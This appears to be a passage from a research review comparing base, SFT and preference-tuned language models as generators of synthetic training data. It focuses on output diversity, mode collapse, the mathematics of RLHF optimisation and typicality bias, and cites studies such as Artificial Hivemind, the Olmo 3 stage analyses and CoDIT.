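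Base models did better than tuned ones when giving one answer per call, but they still did not do well. The average distance from the target was 0.19 for the base model and 0.34 for the tuned one with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 and 0.45 with Mistral 7B, and 0.20 and 0.54 with Qwen2.5 7B. Every base model missed both uneven five-way targets by a wide margin. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama came closer than the base model, with a distance of 0.02 against 0.15.

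These comparisons are flawed because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts had none. Jang and colleagues avoided this flaw in a second experiment by using the same prompt throughout. They took the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version and added different amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the difference added, 0.459 with all of it, and 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued from the same base model on trillions of tokens without instruction tuning, sampled slightly better than the base model.

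In OLMo 2, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Mistral also became much worse after tuning that its developers describe as SFT without RLHF. Preference tuning therefore adds to a problem that SFT can start.

Later tuned models differ widely in how much their answers vary. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. Because a result from one tuned model may not hold for another, a team should probably run this kind of test on a candidate generator, which takes only a few minutes.

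### Comparisons with people

If the aim is text like people's, a model's random choices should be compared with human data rather than with an even spread. People asked for a random number also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so a model trained on human text that does the same may imitate people well even if it is poor at choosing randomly.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared five pairs of open 7-billion-parameter models, each with one preference-tuned model and one without preference tuning. In one task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". If people hold different associations, their choices should differ more from other people's than from their own earlier ones. People scored 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored well below that. Preference-tuned models scored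 about 0.5 lower than their counterparts, so preference tuning slightly widened the gap with people.

In the other task, people and models were asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about American politicians. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of a word. For people, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.08 lower than their counterparts without preference tuning, a few of which reached the human level. The Gemma pair was a partial exception to this effect. Unlike people, the models generally didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals.

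This study provides almost no evidence about base models. Only one of the ten models, Llama 2, was a base model, and Murthy and colleagues excluded it because too many of its answers were invalid. The other pairs compare a preference-tuned model with an instruction-tuned one, and the models in some pairs also differ in their SFT data.

The shortfall is larger on opinion surveys. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew surveys as 100 personas, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they repeated some of these questions 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the persona–question pairs. Real people who fit the same persona don't all agree. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked directly for the distribution of opinion. Varying the question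 wording and the order of the options between calls lowered the distance for the pooled answers to 0.36, so varied prompts restore some of the missing variety.

Tuned models can also be too diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If $p(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the model's probability for it, the collision ratio is

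$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

If people divide evenly between two options and the model always picks one, $R$ is 1/0.5 = 2, and the model has half as many effective choices as the population. Values above 1 indicate too little diversity, and values below 1 indicate too much.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large social surveys. Three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. For computer programs, they replaced exact matches with a measure of structural similarity and compared the models' solutions with those that people had submitted. Both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models too varied, with median ratios across the four running from 0.74 to 1.64. (Fine-tuning on enough human data moved all four towards 1.)

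Skobelev and colleagues didn't test the untuned Qwen models, so this result doesn't show that tuning made the models broader. The programming comparison may also overstate their variety. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and there are more ways to write a wrong program than a right one. Still, the result is good evidence that a tuned model isn't always narrower than people, and that the same model can have about the right amount of variety on one task and too much on another.

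### Open-ended writing

Stories, advice and dilemmas are harder to assess than survey answers because no one has a list of the possible outputs. The best-known early study is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues. They found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data but produced less diverse summaries, both for a single prompt and across prompts. However, Skobelev and colleagues point out that the study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following.

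West and Potts asked the 70B base model, the full Tulu model and Llama-Instruct for four-line poems on everyday topics, then had people compare the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. On each of four topics, the base model wrote the poem that ranked first for originality, but it never ranked first for pleasantness and did so only once for overall preference. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and it judged the best single poem rather than the variety of the set. But the printed examples clearly show a narrower style in Llama-Instruct, whose five poems about coffee use only two different first lines and whose five poems about sleep all begin with "Softly".

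The base model's coffee poems cover subjects from brain chemistry to poison and unrequited love, but they were less popular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. If raters prefer pleasant writing to original writing, as they did here, training on their choices will probably make a model's writing somewhat less original.

Using several tuned models may not restore the variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models sometimes wrote the same motto word for word. Metaphors about time from all 25 models appeared to fall into two groups,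 "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues don't determine what causes the similarity. Their main comparison isn't between base models and their tuned versions, so the similarity could come from pretraining data, tuning, or models training on one another's outputs.

It is also unclear how much similarity there is to explain. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its results only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, looking at pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32%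 of them exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

Of the two groups of metaphors for time, rivers appeared in 90% of the original models' answers and weaving in only 3%. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and that nobody knows how often people would use it if asked the same question. They asked a small group of paid participants, but gave up on the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

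### What counts as variety

Two measures of diversity can move in opposite directions on the same texts. Proskurina and colleagues, whose calibration results appeared earlier, also had each model write five explanations for every answer it chose. They measured the share of distinct two-word sequences and how much the five explanations differed from one another. On CommonsenseQA, tuning raised the share of distinct sequences from 0.719 to 0.750 for Mistral and from 0.709 to 0.731 for Llama. But tuning made the explanations more alike for all three models on all three benchmarks. Both patterns held for Mistral and Llama on CommonsenseQA when the comparison included only questions on which the base and tuned models chose the same answer, with explanations cut to equal length.

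Embedding measures can mislead too, as they did with the flavour text in Zhu and colleagues' persona problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread out considerably and the most common idea became less dominant. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

Counting ideas directly is better, but it requires deciding what to count. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, then calculated the effective number of comparisons, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of label $i$. For 750 answers from 15 newer models, the result was 6.2. But some answers listed several metaphors, and among the answers that gave just one, the effective number was 1.9. Rivers dominated both counts, but including the answers with several metaphors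 makes the models look more than three times as varied.

Alignment data needs enough examples of the cases a team wants its model to handle, so the target is seldom an even spread and needn't be human frequencies. If most people who write to an advice column ask about money and relationships, a faithful sample of their letters will have too few dilemmas about whistleblowing or medical consent for a team that wants its model to handle them. The team could label each dilemma by its underlying conflict and count the different conflicts among the usable items. By that measure, a base model that copies human frequencies can fall short too, and a tuned model with a good list of topics may do well even if it is a poor random sampler.

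## Why does preference tuning narrow the output, and at which stage?

Preference tuning gives some answers a higher reward than others, and its objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Raters also tend to prefer familiar text, which narrows the output further. But SFT can narrow a model before preference tuning begins, and in some model families it causes most of the narrowing.

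### From rewards to probabilities

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

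$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that increases with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. DPO targets a solution of the same form.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The first answer's odds start at 1.5 to 1. The reward difference multiplies them by $\exp(0.2/0.05)$, about 55, which raises them to 82 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

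A reward gap of 0.2 is small, meaning that about 55% of raters prefer the first answer under the preference model that RLHF uses to learn rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With no KL penalty, the best model would always give the majority's answer, even if raters split 51 to 49. A much stronger penalty doesn't reproduce the raters' split either. With $\beta$ at 1, the first answer in the example would have a probability of 65%, because the reference model's own leaning still affects the result.

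The answer that wins need not be one that the reference model favoured. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the final probability of the option with the highest reward:

$$\pi^*(y_1)\ \ge\ \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the option's reference probability and $\Delta$ is its lead in reward over every other option. When $\beta$ is 0.05, an option with a reference probability of 1% and a lead of 0.5 ends up with a probability above 99%.

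If two answers have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. A good answer that was rare in the reference model therefore stays rare compared with an equally good common one, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint, so preference tuning tends to preserve any narrowness that SFT introduced among equally good answers.

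In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that mode collapse comes mainly from the objective being optimised. When the KL penalty is weak, the optimum is itself concentrated, so an algorithm that reached it exactly would still produce a narrow model. A common explanation is instead the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. Lambert explains that SFT minimises forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for missing things its target contains. Reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, under which a model can settle on one kind of good output and neglect the rest. However, GX-Chen and colleagues find that penalties based on forward KL can have concentrated optima too.

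Raising $\beta$ has a limited benefit. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *ARMOR* (2026), a larger $\beta$ sharply reduced the penalized divergence, but coverage of the reference model's outputs recovered much more slowly.

A reward that only marks answers right or wrong can still narrow the output, even though all right answers earn the same. The ideal solution would drop the wrong answers and keep the reference model's mix of right ones, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a real network usually can't represent that mix exactly. When $\beta$ is small, any gain in the share of right answers outweighs the loss of some kinds of right answer, so training favours a narrow set that the model can produce reliably.

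### Raters prefer familiar text

Rewards may also measure something besides quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also proposes a prompting method of that name, argue that raters favour typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text to be truer when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias and write the reward as

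$$r(x,y)=u(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

plus a noise term that later cancels. Here $u(x,y)$ is the answer's real quality, the log-probability represents how typical the answer is, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. In the solution above, the extra term becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the power $\alpha/\beta$, and it combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there:

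$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the power is 3. Take three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The bias has most influence where many answers are equally good, as they are when a team asks for an ethical dilemma. Quality can't separate the candidates, so familiarity does. (If the narrowed model then writes the next model's training data, the sharpening can happen again.)

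Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and used base models to measure how predictable each answer was. Their estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when its lead in predictability over the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

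In four other preference datasets, base models assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of these datasets, UltraFeedback, so replacing human labellers with a model may not avoid the bias.

This is good evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero. It is weaker evidence that typicality bias is a main cause of mode collapse, because two equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as clarity. Clear writing is probably more predictable than muddled writing, and raters have good reason to prefer it.

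The estimates of $\alpha$ also can't be used directly in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.0057, and with $\beta$ at 0.05 the power is about 1.1 instead of 12. Even a power of 1.1 can matter a great deal, because the probabilities of whole answers differ enormously. If one answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than another's, the bias alone multiplies its odds by about 300.

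### Narrow examples and the chat format

SFT has no reward to exaggerate. Skobelev and colleagues show that it has no built-in tendency to make outputs narrower or broader than the data. They write $C$ for the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide, and prove that

$$\bigl|C(p)-C(q)\bigr|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution behind the SFT data and $q$ is the model. A model that learns its data well enough must therefore end up with about the same variety as the data. That is good news if the examples are varied, but the theorem applies equally to a dataset in which one or two models wrote all the answers.

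A few thousand post-training examples may be enough to make a model repeat a story pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Training for too long on the same examples also narrows the output. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured the entropy of its next-token probabilities, which is lower when the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens. Entropy fell from 0.184 after two passes through the data to 0.024 after 32, while accuracy on a set of competition problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%.

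The chat format may also narrow the output. Zhang and colleagues and Mozo Quesada and colleagues both cite research in which chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation, reduced diversity. But the format can't be the only cause, because sampling still got worse when Jang and colleagues held the prompt fixed in their experiment on model weights.

### Which stage loses the most

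Published studies disagree about which stage causes most of the loss of diversity, and some of the disagreement is real. In January 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras reported a large loss at the preference stage in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They measured semantic diversity as one minus the average embedding similarity of 16 summaries of the same text. Diversity was 0.46 after SFT and fell by about half, to 0.24, after preference tuning with DPO.

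The loss of diversity came with a higher win rate. A language-model judge preferred the model's news summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time after SFT and 58% after DPO. The January study describes this trade-off between generalisation and diversity, which was starkest when a larger model wrote the preferred summaries. DPO on that data raised the win rate to 79%, but semantic diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08. About a tenth of the summaries followed a single template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same synthetic preferences kept more diversity, at 0.22 to 0.25.

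Better generalisation didn't always reduce diversity this much. SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries had a diversity of 0.31 and a win rate of 57% on news, almost the same win rate as DPO on Reddit data alone.

The same team found a different pattern in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which followed 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through post-training on 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage, alongside Zhang and colleagues' results for poems from Tulu 3.

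| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Tulu 3, 70B (poems) | 46% | 24% | – |

In Olmo 3 Think, almost all of the diversity loss came at SFT. In Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO removed a further 23 points. Tulu 3 lost more than half its diversity at SFT, and DPO then removed nearly half of what remained, so either stage could be considered responsible, depending on how one measures the loss. In Jang and colleagues' OLMo 2 results, sampling error rose by similar amounts at SFT and DPO.

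Instruct's SFT is the most informative case because it began from the Think SFT checkpoint, whose output had already narrowed. Further SFT restored about 40% of the lost diversity on the median task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources of the training answers. Only two models wrote the answers for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT models. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training new models with more or fewer sources. The datasets also differed in other ways, because Instruct's left out the written reasoning and added examples of calling software functions.

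The researchers tested whether Think's output was narrow because the model reasons before it answers. Making it skip its reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks and, with small exceptions such as story writing, did not restore diversity, so the narrowing was in the weights.

DPO had little effect on Think, probably because little diversity was left. If the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already writes, training on the pair changes the model little. Think and Instruct finished with similar levels of diversity, which suggests that the SFT data affected when diversity was lost more than how much remained.

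The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT, DPO or a KL penalty. With $\beta$ at zero, the formula predicts that a model will give only the answers with the highest reward. Yet these models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and even those rewarded for working code kept about 90% on code tasks. The formula describes the optimum, and real training can stop far short of it. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

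### The SFT checkpoint as a generator

Base models' outputs vary partly because some contain mistakes, so losing some of that diversity doesn't hurt a team that wants good data. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much of the drop in diversity remained when they compared only correct outputs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, but on one set of programming problems, less than 10% did.

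Ethical dilemmas have no such check, but the results on similar tasks are discouraging. Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, compared with 62% across all tasks. In story writing, the base model's 16 outputs contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Judges still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time, so a team that filters only by quality could easily miss the repetition.

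The SFT checkpoint is therefore a third candidate for writing data, alongside the base model and the finished assistant. It can follow a request for a dilemma about medical consent, and it hasn't yet been through preference tuning. In Olmo 3 Instruct, its output is nearly twice as diverse as the final model's, and in Tulu 3, its poems are about twice as diverse as the DPO checkpoint's. In Olmo 3 Think, its output is no more diverse than the final model's.

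If the developer has published the SFT checkpoint, a team can find out which case applies by giving the same few hundred requests to that checkpoint and the final model, then comparing the variety of usable dilemmas each produces.

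## What does tuning add that a data generator needs?

Tuning makes a model much more likely to do the task in a prompt, in the right format and with fewer mistakes. A base model can do much of the same work, but a team has to throw away more of its output. Whether the base model's extra variety makes up for this waste depends largely on how easily the team can recognise a bad item.

### How base models fail

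A generator writing ten thousand dilemmas with answers has to follow a specification, keep to a format, stay on topic, get facts right, avoid harmful text and revise its drafts.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) gives a well-known example of a base model failing to follow a request. OpenAI asked GPT-3, the base model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang. That is a reasonable continuation if the prompt comes from a list of writing tasks, and nothing in the prompt ruled that out. InstructGPT, the tuned version, began to explain the moon landing.

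Small details of format can stop a base model from answering an instruction. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Gemma 2 9B the chat template of its tuned version, and it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. To get answers, they had to rename the second speaker from "model" to "assistant" and add colons. Tuned models, by contrast, have trouble continuing plain documents. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models a 500-word passage to continue in the same style. The base models simply continued it, but the tuned models tended to summarise the passage, rate it or answer the questions in it, and needed an explicit instruction to continue.

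A base model can also copy its examples too closely. When Zhu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to invent coding questions, the base model repeated phrases from the three examples in its prompt. Its questions had an average similarity of about 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the tuned model's. On their other tasks, the tuned model's outputs were more alike.

The same base model wrote a school mathematics problem and then got the answer wrong. Good calibration doesn't prevent such errors, because sampling from a perfectly calibrated model that is 60% sure of an answer will still produce something else 40% of the time. Invented facts are a related problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured them in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made things up in 41%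 of cases and InstructGPT in 21%.

Tuning also reduces harmful text, though by less than one might expect. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. When Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, the base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Refusals can be a problem in a generator, though, because a team teaching a model to handle harmful requests needs something to write those requests.

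An early test found no clear advantage for tuned models at revision, though they should have one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) had models remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, which is weak evidence of a difference given standard errors of 1.3 points on each. Size mattered far more, since no smaller model reached 9%. This was one narrow task with early models, and tuned models can certainly revise well now. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, rewriting by tuned models raised the quality score of base-model drafts on every task.

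### The InstructGPT comparison

A result from Ouyang and colleagues made tuned models the default. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then trained it using RLHF with rankings from about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

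The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples to put it into an instruction-following mode. OpenAI suggested at the time that tuning "unlocks" abilities the base model already has, since tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. URIAL later got respectable single answers from base models through prompting alone, which partly supports this view.

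The InstructGPT comparison also scored answers one at a time. That is a sensible way to test a model that will write answers to dilemmas, but a model that will write the dilemmas themselves also needs to produce varied ones, which this test doesn't measure.

### Counting only usable variety

Random characters are extremely diverse and useless as data. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that pass a quality check. For $K$ outputs $g_1,\dots,g_K$ to one prompt, their "effective semantic diversity" is

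$$D=\frac{\bigl|\{S(g_k) : V(g_k)=1\}\bigr|}{K}$$

where $V(g)$ is 1 if an output is valid and $S(g)$ is its meaning. The top line counts the different meanings among the valid outputs. It resembles Sorensen and colleagues' yield, except that two outputs with different wording and the same meaning count once.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, and 8 of them work and all do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. Suppose a tuned model also writes 32 programs, and 20 of them work, but those 20 do only 12 different things. Its score is 12/32, or 0.375. The tuned model repeats itself more but still produces more distinct working programs.

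Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in code. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify a program's input but not what it should do, and drew 32 programs per task from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and their tuned versions. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and counted two programs as having the same meaning if they returned the same results. At producing valid programs with different meanings, preference-tuned models beat base models by about 1.3 standard deviations and SFT models by about 0.8. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the SFT models, so their advantage came from writing more programs that worked.

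The evidence from stories is less favourable to preference tuning. A language model rated each story's quality from 0 to 1 and judged how similar the stories in each pair were. Each pair's score is the two quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus the similarity. The table shows the average score, out of 100, over three kinds of prompt. The SFT and DPO models are from the Tulu series, and Meta tuned the models in the last column.

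| Starting model | Base | Tulu SFT | Tulu DPO | Meta's tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 7.5 |

SFT accounts for almost all of Tulu's improvement over the base models. The SFT and DPO models both average 16.9 in Shypula and colleagues' raw scores, although their summary statistics report a further large gain from preference tuning. Meta's tuned models score below the base model in every row. So for stories, the benefit depends on the tuning recipe, and the SFT checkpoint does as well as any later one.

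These scores apply only partly to training data, because a team can discard bad items before training, whereas the story measure penalises a model for writing them. If half a model's stories are excellent and half are worthless, only a quarter of random pairs contain two excellent stories, so the full set scores a quarter of what the excellent half would score alone.

The number of samples matters too. In the programming example, drawing 320 programs instead of 32 would give the base model about 80 that work. If most of those are still different while the tuned model has begun to repeat itself, the base model could overtake it. Shypula and colleagues call for tests of whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner. They also found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, often produced distinct programs most efficiently per parameter.

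Running a program is an easy way to filter generated code, though a program can run without errors and still do nothing of interest. A team has no such test for ethical dilemmas and must pay for a judge, so a high rate of usable output matters more. Shypula and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the outputs, so their results show which generator supplies more usable variety per sample, but not which one's data trains a better model.

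### Amplifying the effect of tuning

If tuning adds something useful to training data, adding more of it might help. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, test this with a method called CoDIT. They run a post-trained model and its own pretrained version side by side, and score each possible next token $v$ by

$$s(v)=\log P_{\text{post}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})-\log P_{\text{pre}}(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

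where $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. The method picks the token with the highest score, but considers only tokens that satisfy

$$P_{\text{post}}(v)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\max_w P_{\text{post}}(w)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.07 in the main experiments.

Suppose the post-trained model gives "In" a probability of 0.5 and "Here" 0.2, while the pretrained model gives them 0.4 and 0.02. Ordinary decoding favours "In". CoDIT scores "In" at 0.22 and "Here" at 2.30, so it picks "Here", which tuning made ten times as likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.06, the second condition excludes any token to which the post-trained model gives a probability below 0.03, however much tuning raised it.

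Ichinose and colleagues used three post-trained models to answer about 250,000 real user instructions, then trained three smaller or similar-sized base models on each set of answers. On WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real requests, training on CoDIT answers beat training on ordinary answers by 1.4 to 6.0 points across all nine pairings of answering model and trained model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, CoDIT answers raised the win rate by 3.1 to 6.8 points. Results on the smaller MT-Bench were mixed.

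The gains look smaller with a better judge. When GPT-5.5 graded answers to 300 WildBench questions for seven of the combinations, the improvement ranged from zero to 2.1 points. CoDIT also takes about three times as much compute as ordinary generation because it runs two models.

The generator's training stage had a much larger effect. Ichinose and colleagues generated answers with the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct and with the final model, which has also been through DPO and reinforcement learning. With ordinary decoding, a Llama student scored 32.6 on WildBench when trained on the SFT checkpoint's answers and 48.0 when trained on the final model's. The corresponding scores for a Qwen student were 39.8 and 55.2. CoDIT added 2 to 5 points in each case. The SFT checkpoint was a much poorer source of answers here, though it may be an attractive source of varied prompts.

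This is good evidence that what tuning adds is worth passing on, at least for following instructions. It is less certain why CoDIT works. Ichinose and colleagues argue that a student can't absorb its teacher's factual knowledge from example answers, so removing what the two versions of the teacher share makes the answers cleaner training data. In support, they report that a judge rated CoDIT and ordinary answers about equally good, so the students weren't simply imitating better text. Training on CoDIT answers also moved a model's weights in a direction closer to that of the teacher's own tuning, but only slightly (a cosine similarity of 0.149 against 0.132).

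CoDIT may amplify the drawbacks of tuning as well. When Jang and colleagues exaggerated the difference in weights between a base model and its tuned version, the resulting model was worse at sampling from a distribution. CoDIT exaggerates a similar difference in probabilities, and benchmarks that grade one answer at a time wouldn't detect a loss of variety. Ichinose and colleagues also left harmfulness out of their evaluation, so their results provide little evidence about teaching values.

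### Base models that have read tuned models

The choice between base and tuned is less clear-cut than it was in 2022, because recent base models were trained partly on tuned models' text, some of it included by accident. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in a corpus, argues that any large web crawl must now be presumed to contain an unknown amount. Filtering it out is difficult because, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out, nobody can be certain where any single example came from.

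Developers also add such text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how language models can rewrite web pages as pretraining documents. One of its configurations produced more than 10 million documents. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post noted that Alibaba reported including text generated by earlier Qwen models and "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in Qwen2's pretraining data. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions into Olmo 3's midtraining.

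Refusals by base models are ambiguous evidence of this influence. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while many from the newer Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models resembled a chat assistant's. Text from tuned models may therefore have changed how base models refuse more than whether they refuse. Such text could also explain why the Qwen base model, unlike the Gemma one, had no trouble with its chat template.

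A team that wants an untouched base model has few good options. Milička and colleagues say nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output. They compare OpenAI's davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. But davinci-002 is far weaker than current models. The base versions of stronger models are often unavailable, as with Qwen 3 32B, and CoDIT is limited to model families whose developers have published both base and tuned versions.

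Base models exposed to tuned models' text are still more varied than tuned ones. Olmo 3 Base, for example, was far more varied than the models tuned from it.

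## Which generator trains the better student?

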